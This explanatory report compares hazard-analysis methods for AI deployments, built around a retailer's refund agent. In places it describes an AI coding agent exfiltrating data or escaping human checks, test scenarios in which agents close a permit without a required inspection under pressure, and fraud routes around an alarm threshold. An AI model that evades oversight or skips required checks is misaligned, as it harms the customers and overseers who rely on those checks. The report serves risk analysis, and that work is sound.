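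In one scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempt to take data but delays shutting the agent down because the company is under commercial pressure to finish its research. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. Unlike the retailer's manager, these people have the information they need in time, so a faster alarm would not help, though a rule giving security staff the final decision might.

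In another scenario, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nobody finds out because the company has no way to confirm that it worked. The retailer should check its "suspend" command for the same weakness by suspending the agent on a quiet day and watching whether the payments stop.

The analysis found causes missing from an earlier published argument that such an agent could be safe. That argument was a sketch and did not aim to be exhaustive, so the comparison favors STPA. A fairer test would apply STPA to a real deployment and compare the results with what the company's own staff had already found.

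### Three methods applied to an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar setting, an AI coding agent inside a company that develops advanced AI. They asked how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They had no inside access, so they modelled a generic company from public documents and applied three methods to it.

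In the first, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), analysts examine a written description of how an organisation intends to work. They check whether every control has someone responsible for it and a source of feedback, and whether the people in charge can coordinate. AI developers publish no single document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and current law.

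Their model of the company's controls has 21 rows, and they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. The documents describe monitoring and access restrictions in some detail but contain much less about who sets the policies behind them. Several duties have no named owner, including assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, reporting incidents to the regulator, and pausing or restricting a model. A senior safety officer can expand deployment by allowing temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody has a matching power to reduce it.

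These are gaps in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that a company may have filled them internally. But the model combines documents from several companies, so a duty that only one company assigns can look covered. An individual company's published documents could therefore have more gaps than the model shows.

The retailer can apply the same test in a few minutes. The manager may raise the £200 limit when staff complain about delays, but it may be nobody's job to lower it again.

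Carlucci and colleagues then used STPA, treating a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent as controllers. They highlight a case in which the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the approval procedure is slow or because a warning arrives late. A late warning is also the retailer's problem, although the setting is very different.

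Their third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), describes work as a set of connected activities. Analysts look for ways that ordinary variation in several activities could combine to cause harm, even if the controls work as designed. In one pattern that Carlucci and colleagues found, people make a series of reasonable adjustments over several months, such as granting exceptions to permission rules, and all of them weaken the safeguards. In another, the company replaces the model overnight but leaves the safeguards tuned to the old one.

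The refund agent could drift in the same way. Suppose the manager raises the limit to £500, requests double to 10,000 a day, and the staff still have time to review only 100 cases. At one refund per request, the most the agent could pay in a normal day has risen from £1 million to £5 million, while the share of cases reviewed has fallen from 2% to 1%. Each change was sensible at the time, and no single command looks unsafe.

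FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They also point out that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. This makes it a poor choice for studying fraudsters or an agent that works against its owner. They recommend STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, but ran all three in parallel, so they have not tested that order.

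### Adapting STPA to systems that learn

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns how much insulin to give a patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that all four steps still applied but each needed some adaptation, and they turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE.

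The losses they consider include damage to creativity and diversity as well as death and injury. They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis warning is only advice if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The same could happen at the retailer if the manager starts judging reviewers by how often they agree with the agent, because the reviewers' reports would then no longer be an independent check on it.

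PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which an AI system changes faster than its safeguards, for example after retraining or when people start using it for new purposes. Analysts using STPA on conventional equipment can usually assume that the equipment's abilities are fixed. However, none of the three case studies involved an AI agent, and Rismani and colleagues warn that describing everything as command and feedback can miss how people make decisions together.

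A harder problem is that nobody can read a neural network's reasons for choosing an action. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) address this in *RL-STPA* by replacing part of the on-paper analysis with experiments. Their method applies to systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They divide the system's task into phases, vary the conditions in each one, and look for loss scenarios in the results.

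One test used a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly through a forest. In the obstacle-avoidance phase with no wind, the drone succeeded in every flight with a single tree in its way and in 90% of flights with a cluster of three. Wind also lowered its success rate, to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Analysis on paper could have identified wind as a danger, but not the wind speed at which performance would drop sharply.

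Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. Their results suggest that this conclusion is too generous. Even with a single tree and no wind, the drone sometimes came closer than the 0.25 metres they had set as the minimum. They counted those flights as successes because the drone did not crash, but they had listed coming too close as a hazard, and a hazard counts in STPA even when no loss follows. The perfect success rate was also based on only 20 flights, and a drone that failed one flight in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing all 20.

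The retailer could borrow the approach by sending the refund agent fictional claims and changing one condition at a time, such as the language, the length of the message or the number of claims per hour. The results would help explain the "issue refund" column of the table, but little of the "suspend the agent" column, because those causes come from the manager and the review process.

### What the analysis costs

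*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive. For a first trial at an AI company, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests assigning one or two people, who would need a few weeks of training if they already worked in system safety. It cites a pilot at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work. The analysts also need time from people who know how the system really operates. At the retailer, these include the reviewers and the engineers who maintain the payment system.

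STPA's output grows quickly. Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios from only seven commands. They found the scenarios too detailed to use and condensed them into 35 general types. STPA does not rank its findings, and Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because public documents gave them no sound basis for estimating severity or likelihood. A team with a small budget can limit its analysis to the hazards linked to its worst losses, but it still has to draw the whole control structure first.

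The results also depend on where the analysts draw the system's boundary, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw it differently. They drew theirs around the AI company, so their six losses are all losses to the company, and harm to the public appears only indirectly. The retailer has to decide whether its model's supplier is inside the system. If the supplier is outside, a sudden change of model is an external condition that the deployment has to withstand. If the supplier is inside, "replace the model" is a command, and the team has to examine what happens when the supplier gives it before the retailer has tested the new version. Including the supplier makes the analysis longer, but it could lead the retailer to ask for advance notice of updates in its contract.

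## What each method finds and misses

The retailer's team has examined the same refund agent in four ways and found different problems each time. In a USENIX article, engineers at Google explain that any hazard analysis method has a model of the system, a theory of how problems arise and a procedure for finding them. In FMEA, the model is a list of parts and the theory is that accidents begin when a part fails. A team using it has little reason to question a review report that is accurate and arrives on time, even if it describes the wrong day.

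### The methods side by side

| | Catastrophising step | Adversarial phase | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | An unacceptable outcome | An opponent with a goal | A part and its job | A command |
| **Intent** | Only if someone thinks of an attacker | Yes, this is its purpose | Only if the team enters attacks as failure modes | Partly, if the team assumes hostile conditions |
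| **Interactions** | Only if someone imagines them | Yes, where an attacker could combine weaknesses | Weak, because the team rates each row separately | Strong |
| **Gradual decline** | Weak, unless the team looks for harms that recur every day | Weak, apart from patient attackers | Weak, because ratings go out of date | Partial |
| **Missing feedback** | Rarely | Where a delay would help an attacker | Partly, through the detection rating | Strong |
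| **Cost** | Hours | Days, or longer with live testing | Days, rising with the number of parts | Weeks or months, rising with the number of commands |
| **Record** | List of outcomes, with short stories | Attack tree and written assumptions | Worksheet with ratings, owners and dates | Control structure, unsafe commands and loss scenarios |

Most published cost figures are for STPA, so the other three entries are rough estimates for a deployment the size of the refund agent.

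STPA takes the most effort for teams that have never used it. Google reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop gave engineers a solid start, but that drawing a useful control structure took more time, practice and expert help. The effort may still be worthwhile. Google's five-month pilot found defects, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* quotes the company's judgement, made with hindsight, that doing the analysis beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

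*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items in an analysis can grow exponentially, but the growth it describes is proportional to the number of commands. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those has four types of cause, so there are up to 16 combinations per command. The refund agent's two main commands have up to 32, which a small team can manage. An organisation with 50 commands would have up to 800, and some combinations would produce several scenarios.

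None of the four methods is good at finding gradual decline, because a rating in a worksheet or a condition in an attack tree describes the system on the day someone checked it. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to study such decline, but an easier precaution for the retailer is to repeat the loss calculation whenever someone changes a limit or the number of requests rises sharply.

### Four hazards at the retailer

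The catastrophising step is the most reliable way to identify the risk to a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. The FMEA worksheet and the STPA hazards also include disclosing an address, but the team gave it the right weight there because it already knew what could happen. An engineer who started with the worksheet would probably write "personal data disclosed" and rate it as an ordinary privacy breach. Someone looking for ways to steal from the retailer would have no reason to consider it.

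The adversarial phase is better at finding ways around a safeguard that works. The alarm proposed in the STPA example sounds when refunds exceed £15,000 in an hour. Ordinary requests account for at most about £6,250 of that, so a fraud ring that learned the threshold could take up to £8,750 an hour, or £210,000 a day, without setting off the alarm. The next morning's review would probably expose a fraud of this size, but the first day's money would be gone. A team using FMEA would find no failure to record, because the alarm works as designed. A team using STPA might check whether the alarm could sound too late but not consider someone who deliberately avoids triggering it.

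FMEA turned up the case where the agent copies an account number from a message and sends the refund to the wrong account. This failure is too minor for a list of worst outcomes, and it can happen without an attacker. The STPA table also misses it, because the team focused on whether and when the agent should issue a refund, not where the money went.

That row deserves more attention than its Low priority suggests. If the agent copies account numbers from messages, a fraudster who knows another customer's order number could write in and give their own account number. The team would discover this only if whoever filled in the worksheet showed it to whoever drew the attack tree.

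The hazard best suited to STPA is that the manager relies on Monday's report during Tuesday's fraud. The catastrophising step identified the size of the loss, and the attack tree included the next-day review as a condition, but only STPA's control structure showed that more recent information was available.

### Fault trees, event trees, bow-ties and HAZOP

Several older techniques overlap with these four. A fault tree resembles an attack tree without the attacker. An event tree for the refund agent might start with a lost connection and branch on whether each safeguard works.

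A bow-tie diagram places one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Analysts add the controls that should prevent the event and those that should limit the damage. The retailer could use one to show a manager that it has several checks to prevent a false refund but almost nothing to stop the losses afterwards.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team, usually of five or six people and a leader, considers how a process could deviate from its design. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP for an AI coding agent because the method assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose and does not account for an adversary.

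Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries. They favoured those that can deal with rare but extreme events, complex interactions and differing expert opinions. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which have economic and political causes as well as technical ones, but that variations on them could be very useful.

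Koessler and Schuett's review of ten techniques only partly helps in choosing among the four methods. It covers STPA and scenario analysis, which is similar to the catastrophising step. It does not cover FMEA, and they left out red teaming because it is already established in information security.

### Head-to-head studies outside AI

The most carefully designed comparison is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. For each method, they had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the system's software.

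| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness and the extra time STPA took were both statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

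Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of correct answers that someone has found. Here the three averages add up to 100%, so each is a method's share of everything the students wrote down. A group could score higher by writing more requirements, whether or not they were useful. The STPA groups produced about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so their lead per minute was only about 10%. But they used almost all of the two hours allowed, and might have found more with more time.

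The second measure is better because it doesn't reward a group for listing many requirements of the same type. But STPA's lead over FMEA on this measure is small, and each average comes from only three group reports. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also took some of their requirement types from a classification by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. A group that had learned from STPA to look for missing feedback would naturally do well on a scale that includes it.

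Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's forward collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. They used experienced analysts, but only one for each method. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not seen those results, then analysed it with FMEA. The two analyses took about the same time.

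The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21, which made 30 different hazards in total. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA, but their hazard-by-hazard list shows 11 that came only from STPA. The counts differ because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA ones. If each broad hazard is counted once, 11 hazards are common to both and the FMEA analyst's total falls from 21 to 19. The STPA analyst then found 73% of the 30 hazards and the FMEA analyst 63%. On either count, each analyst missed more than a quarter of the 30.

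The two methods found more similar types of hazard than the theory behind them would suggest. The published percentages imply that five hazards involved interactions between components. The STPA analyst found all five and the FMEA analyst found three. FMEA did as well as STPA at finding software errors, although STPA's supporters had said traditional methods could not identify them. The STPA analysis gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors such as delayed signals.

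Only the FMEA analyst, using a version of the method that allows attacks as failure modes, found a hazard involving an attacker, who impersonates one of the system's measuring devices. The hazard's severity was rated 5 out of 5, but its likelihood was rated 1, which brought its risk priority number down to 15 out of a possible 125. A team working through the highest numbers first would have reached it late.

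Each method had only one analyst, so differences in the results could come from the method or the person. The FMEA analyst had 20 years in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five years in research. Two people using the same method might also have produced lists that differed by several hazards.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) considers the four methods for a similar automatic braking system. It compares them using a framework for studying whether people accept and use a technology, so it addresses how practical the methods are more than how many real hazards they find. It also discusses combining them.

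### The missing comparisons

No published study appears to have compared a catastrophising step or a full adversarial phase directly with FMEA or STPA. The premortem experiments included neither method, so they cannot show whether imagining disasters reveals more than FMEA or STPA would in the same amount of time.

The closest evidence on adversarial methods is a 2007 experiment by Tor Stålhane and Guttorm Sindre, summarised by Sulaman and colleagues, that compared FMEA with misuse cases. Misuse cases were better for finding failures in how users interact with a system, and FMEA was better for finding failures in its inner workings. This fits the pattern at the retailer, but listing misuse cases is only one part of an adversarial phase. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) compares two adversarial techniques with each other,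 so it doesn't help a team decide whether to use either instead of FMEA.

The evidence for AI systems is even thinner. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* draws on interviews with people who build machine-learning systems and treats FMEA and STPA as complementary. Interviews can show whether practitioners would be willing to use a method, but not how many hazards they would miss with it. *Beyond the ML Model* applied both methods to image generators, but as a demonstration on a single type of product, not a controlled comparison.

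More recent work on AI has mostly examined STPA without FMEA. Rismani and colleagues used only STPA on their three AI systems. They learned about the sepsis warning from one meeting and a published paper, the insulin system from monthly meetings over eight months, and the image generators from eight interviews and a workshop. If they had compared hazard counts across the systems, the differences could have reflected how much they knew about each one.

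Carlucci and colleagues ran three methods on one AI coding agent, but they rejected FMEA in advance because it concentrates on individual parts. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given the same AI agent to separate FMEA and STPA teams and compared their findings.

### Is STPA simply better?

Studies other than the student experiment also support STPA. Sulaman and colleagues describe an analysis of a Japanese cargo spacecraft in which STPA identified every cause that earlier fault trees had found, plus others in the software and in how the parts fitted together. In another study of a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean, STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also concludes that STPA is a better choice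 than functional hazard analysis, which examines how each of a system's functions could fail.

STPA's developers, or people working with them, carried out many of the favourable comparisons. Sulaman and colleagues gave this as a reason for doing their own comparison. The Stuttgart researchers were not neutral either, since a member of their group was developing software to support STPA. This doesn't make the findings false, and anyone can check whether an official document lacks a particular requirement. But an analyst who knows the earlier results and wants a new method to succeed has an advantage over the original team. That team might also have found more with extra months and a second attempt.

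A longer list can also contain fewer real hazards. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards for the refund agent, of which 15 are duplicates and five are impossible, and another team lists 25 that are all real and distinct. The first team has found only 20 real hazards, and someone must spend time sorting them from the rest. Most of the comparisons had no independent list of real hazards to check against. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that experienced analysts could build one for future studies.

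Koessler and Schuett, who reviewed many techniques, were also less enthusiastic about STPA than its advocates. They gave it the lowest of their three levels of endorsement, "encouraged", while they "recommended" bow-ties and "strongly recommended" risk matrices. Carlucci and colleagues cite this review when they set bow-ties aside in favour of methods such as STPA, although it endorses bow-ties more strongly. The levels reflect the reviewers' judgement about what would help AI companies, not a trial of which technique finds more hazards.

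STPA is probably the best of the four methods for finding missing feedback and conflicts between people, software and rules, but the evidence does not justify using it alone. In the only study that matched two analysts' hazards one by one, STPA alone would have missed eight of the 30, including the attacker.

### Choosing and combining methods

Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several methods in any situation, but do not specify when each one is needed. No study has established when a quick analysis is enough, so any rule is a matter of judgement. A sensible rule is to base the number of methods on the severity of the worst credible case, and the level of detail on the size of the deployment.

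Every deployment needs the catastrophising step, because the other methods depend on knowing which losses matter. The team should add an adversarial session if strangers can send messages to the system or if it can act without approval. An afternoon on these two may be enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for a clerk to check and cannot see payments or personal records.

If the worst credible case is a loss that the organisation would struggle to absorb, the team should also draw a control structure and use FMEA on the parts that handle money, data or messages. Drawing a control structure takes much less time than a full STPA, and the one for the refund agent needed only four rows. The team should complete the STPA if several people or agents give commands, and spend more of its time on FMEA if a single agent uses many tools.

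All four methods are worth using when someone could die, or when the harm would be widespread and hard to reverse. Different people should do the analyses and compare results only after finishing, since analysts who share ideas early are likely to miss the same things. They should then repeat the adversarial phase on any new safeguards, such as the £15,000 alarm.

By this rule, even a refund desk needs all four methods, because the agent could reveal the address of someone in hiding. But the retailer may be able to reduce the potential harm for less than a long analysis would cost. If engineers remove addresses from everything the agent can read, most of the remaining losses involve money. The team could then analyse the two main commands with STPA, use FMEA on the payment system and customer database, and postpone the rest of the analysis until the agent gains new permissions.

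## Using language models to carry out the analysis

Applying all four methods to the refund agent would take weeks of people's time, whereas a language model can produce a list of hazards in minutes. Teams already use models to propose outcomes, fill in FMEA worksheets and write test scenarios. Researchers have mostly measured how many entries the models produce and how good raters think they are, but neither measure shows how many real hazards a model finds.

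### Proposing outcomes

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which a total of 54 people listed an AI system's benefits and risks and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered software for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams assigned to each system could ask a tool built on GPT-4.1 for hints, ideas or help with grouping, and the other half worked without AI. Experts then rated every entry.

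For the chatbot, teams using AI produced 48% more entries, and raters found their entries more plausible but no more novel. But most of the extra entries were benefits and remedies. The number of risks rose only 20%, from 80 to 96. With three teams in each group, that is about five more risks per team, and one unusually productive team could account for the difference. For kidney allocation, the number of risks rose from 42 to 46, with little improvement in quality.

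The experiment counted the risks and rated their quality, but nobody checked them against an independent list of real hazards. Worryingly, the chatbot teams with AI felt less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it than the other chatbot teams did, although they had listed more risks.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tested a more elaborate tool in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. A language model plays people with a stake in a companion chatbot, such as a parent, a pharmacist and a policy maker. Each simulated person suggests others to include and passes risks along a network to some of them, and the recipients add their own. One version of the tool then prioritizes risks from simulated people who connect otherwise separate groups.

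Zhou and colleagues tested whether this helps people by recruiting 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and dividing them into 11 teams. Six teams started from a list of risks from the network, and the other five started from an equally long list that AI practitioners had written. The teams with the network's list named an average of 21.1 risks each, against 15.6 for the others. The whole difference was in indirect consequences, since both groups averaged 5.2 immediate ones.

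This experiment counted and categorised risks but did not confirm them. Every team started with a list, so the result shows that one list was a better prompt than the other, not that using AI is better than working without it.

The same paper also gives a rough idea of what models miss. Practitioners in earlier workshops had listed 244 risks, and only 108 (44%) matched anything from the network or the simpler AI tools tested alongside it. The practitioners' risks had not been verified either, but a team relying on the tools alone would have missed the other 136. The paper's novelty scores for the tools cover only these matches, so they exclude any risk that no practitioner had listed.

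*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated participants with 42 experts and 42 laypeople. The products they considered included an AI toy and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. The simulated participants produced more risks that expert raters judged to affect society as a whole. But seven specialists who reviewed the lists for three of the products added 19 risks. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them and the message never reached a school or the police.

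These three studies are not independent. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs is an author of all three, and the 244 risks in the network study came from the workshop research by Govers and colleagues. The workshop tool used GPT-4.1, and Fröhling and colleagues generated their risks with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, so newer models may well do better.

### Filling in FMEA rows

In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) used language models to draft FMEA worksheets from architecture diagrams, which show a system's components and the signals between them. They compared the drafts for several car systems with expert-validated answers. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70–90% accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detection. Agreement with an expert's worksheet is better evidence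 of quality than a rater's impression, but it does not confirm that the listed failures are the ones that matter in use.

The remaining errors add up. If each rating is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right in only about half the rows (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Missing a component is worse, because the worksheet then has no rows for it and a reviewer may not notice.

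Poor diagrams made the drafts much less accurate, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect failures. The retailer needs help with detection because its next-day review is too slow. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy use human review to catch mistakes in the drafts. The retailer's reviewer would also have to look for safeguards that are missing from the diagram because nobody has built them, such as a daily payment cap.

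### Writing test scenarios

For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided unsafe behaviour by AI agents into 16 subcategories, and human experts wrote seven example scenarios for each. GPT-5.4 wrote another 100 per subcategory, and a partly automated filter kept 60 of them, which brought the total across all subcategories to 1,072. GPT-5.4 then played a user who pressured the agent in simulated conversations of up to four turns.

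In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but in the records it still needs another fire inspection. The simulated user keeps pressing for progress, and the agent closes the permit without that inspection. Across agents built on 12 models, an average of 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B.

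These figures measure how often agents fail the scenarios, not how many real hazards the scenarios cover. The scenarios were not compared with a set written entirely by people. GPT-5.4 also wrote its scenarios to fit the 16 subcategories it was given, so the exercise was not designed to find new subcategories.

The approach is more useful for varying a known problem. The retailer's testers could write seven false claims and have a model produce 60 variations in different languages and tones. But if all seven were about missing parcels, the testers would probably learn little about claims for damaged goods.

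### Estimating likelihood

FutureSearch found that Claude Opus 4.6 forecasting agents "catastrophize", meaning that they focus too much on the extreme version of an event. An agent correctly judges that version unlikely, then gives the same low probability to the event in any form. The term does not mean that the agents overestimate the chance of disaster.

For example, FutureSearch asked the agent to estimate the probability of a US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The agent estimated 15%, mostly because of obstacles to a much larger attack. In December, a CIA drone hit an empty dock there. The agent also assigned probabilities of 7% and 3% to two diplomatic events that then happened in a milder form than its forecasts had assumed.

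Three surprises do not prove that an agent reasons badly, because events with a 15% chance should happen about 15% of the time. To look for errors more systematically, the company's researchers gave the agent 1,417 questions about events that had already been decided, and let it search only web pages saved before the outcomes were known (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of its worst forecasts, including those furthest from what happened and those that did worst compared with a stronger forecasting system. Including the second group reduced hindsight bias, because the stronger system had not known the outcomes either.

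The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 cases, and the researchers kept only errors that the agent repeated on a second run. Those 24 cases cover several types of error, and the researchers give no separate count for fixating on the extreme version, so its frequency is unknown. FutureSearch has since found Claude Opus 5 more accurate than Opus 4.8 on a newer set of questions, but an overall accuracy score cannot show whether newer models still make this mistake.

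The fault does little harm when a team is listing outcomes, because the team wants the extreme version of each outcome and isn't using probabilities to decide what stays on the list. The main drawback is that the model may leave out milder versions, so the team has to ask for those as well.

It matters far more when someone asks how likely a loss is. Suppose the retailer asks a model for the chance of losing more than £9,000 to fraud in a day. The model might base its estimate on thousands of customers sharing a wording that always works, and give 2%. But a small fraud ring could cause such a loss with 50 false claims of £200. The retailer might then reject a safeguard against a loss it is quite likely to suffer.

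FutureSearch recommends telling the model which range of outcomes to consider. The retailer could ask separately about daily losses above £1,000, £10,000, £100,000 and £1 million. The probability should not rise with the threshold, so if it does, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight models with 287 questions and found that, on average, the best agents matched the market consensus when they could search for information. But on about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse than a forecaster who always answered 50%. Some of those misses are unavoidable, because even a good forecaster is sometimes on the wrong side of 50%. The questions covered subjects such as politics, sport and finance, which have far more published evidence than a model could find about fraud against one retailer's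 new refund agent.

### Duplicates, shared blind spots and anchoring

A model can list one fraud three times, as "coordinated abuse of the refund process", "exploitation by malicious actors" and "financial loss from manipulated claims", and each entry reads well. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, an average run on the AI toy produced 32 risks, of which 27 remained after another language model removed duplicates. For the griefbot, 58 fell to 47. The second model may have missed some duplicates that were worded very differently. Repeated runs also brought diminishing returns, with few new risks after about 20 runs.

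Asking a second model may not fill the gaps. Fröhling and colleagues tried three models from two developers, and all three almost entirely omitted environmental harms. The human specialists, however, pointed out that discarded AI toys would add to electronic waste.

The problem is likely to be worse when one model both builds and reviews the analysis. If a model did not think of the customer in hiding when it wrote the list, it has no new knowledge to help it notice the omission when it checks the list. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios, played the user and served as the main judge. Jia and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three other models, which mostly agreed with it, and had people check a sample. These precautions help to catch wrong verdicts, but they do not identify missing scenarios.

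People can also anchor on whatever list they read first. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each list seems to have steered teams towards some subjects and away from others. Teams that started from the practitioners' list named no risks in the category of AI safety failures and limitations, while those with the network's list averaged 3.5. The practitioners' list led to slightly more privacy and security risks, 1.5 against 1.0.

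Some participants in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues noticed this. One wondered whether the team would have had different ideas without the AI, and another said people became less critical of it when time was short. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long-term use of AI also erodes the skills people need to oversee it. If they are right, a team that always starts from a model's list will gradually get worse at spotting what the list is missing.

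### Dividing the work

A sensible order is that people list outcomes first, the model adds to the list, and a separate reviewer checks the result. No published experiment appears to have compared this order with others, but it addresses each of the problems above.

At the retailer, the clerks, engineers and security staff would write their lists before anyone used the language model. Govers and colleagues found that teams wanted to develop their own ideas first, and that fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI.

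The team then gives the model the description of the deployment and the table of what the agent can access. They should run the model once without the human list, so that the list does not narrow its suggestions, and once with the list, asking only for what is missing. They should ask for a mild, a moderate and an extreme version of each outcome, and record which entries came from the model.

The reviewer should be someone who wrote neither list. Two entries are duplicates only if the same events lead to the same loss. Software that compares wording may treat "customer data disclosed" and "a former partner finds someone in hiding" as duplicates, but merging them under the vaguer label would remove the most serious outcome from the list. A model can group similar entries, which workshop teams found useful, but the reviewer should decide what to delete.

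The reviewer also checks that each entry explains how the deployment could cause the outcome. One specialist in the study by Fröhling and colleagues doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion". An entry like that goes on the list of rejected outcomes unless someone can explain how it could happen.

The same division of labor works for the other tasks. For FMEA, engineers list the parts and the protections that should exist, the model drafts failure modes, and people choose their ratings before seeing the model's. For testing, people write the example attacks, the model varies them, and someone reads a sample of the conversations as well as the automated verdicts.

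Checking entries takes much longer than generating them. At three minutes each, a reviewer needs five hours to check 100, and a tired reviewer may start approving entries without working through the route. The team should therefore ask the model for only as many additions as the reviewer has time to check.

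## Deciding whether and how to deploy

Two managers could study the same list of worst cases and reach opposite decisions about the refund agent because they use different decision rules. Each rule requires different evidence, so the retailer should choose one before paying for more analysis.

### Four decision rules

| Rule | Evidence it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the worst case is intolerable | A credible route to the outcome, and a judgement about what is intolerable | Likelihood, and the benefits of deploying |
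| Choose the option with the smallest worst loss | The worst credible loss under every option, including not deploying | Likelihood, and most benefits |
| Choose the option with the smallest expected loss | The severity and likelihood of every significant loss | How bad a single year could be |
| Deploy if the risk is below a set threshold | A threshold, and evidence that the risk is below it | Whether a safer option exists |

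The rule that requires the least evidence is to refuse deployment whenever the worst case is intolerable. The retailer only has to show that a violent former partner could get a customer's address from the agent, and decide that the possible harm is unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues trace this kind of rule to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons outright instead of managing their risks. The rule is harder to apply when somebody still has to do the work. A caller could also trick a human clerk into reading out an address, so the same rule would close the human-staffed refund desk that the agent would replace.

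Choosing the option with the smallest worst loss avoids this problem by comparing the options. If the worst fraud against human clerks would cost £40,000 and the worst against the agent £3 million, the retailer keeps the clerks. Under this rule, the two options tie on addresses, even if one would fail a hundred times as often, because either could lead to a death. The rule would also reject an agent whose worst loss was £41,000, only £1,000 more than the clerks', however much money the agent saved.

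Minimising expected loss takes savings into account. Suppose the agent saves the retailer £300,000 a year after running costs and ordinary mistakes. The risk of a £3 million fraud outweighs that saving if its yearly chance is above 10%, so the retailer needs to know whether it is. Under this rule, a certain loss of £30,000 a year is also as bad as a 1% yearly chance of losing £3 million, although only the larger loss could bankrupt a small company.

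Showing that a system meets a risk threshold can be very hard, even when the threshold is easy to state. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* notes that some aviation standards require the probability of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers can instead estimate the probability from the known failure rates of parts, but nobody has such figures for the internal components of a language model.

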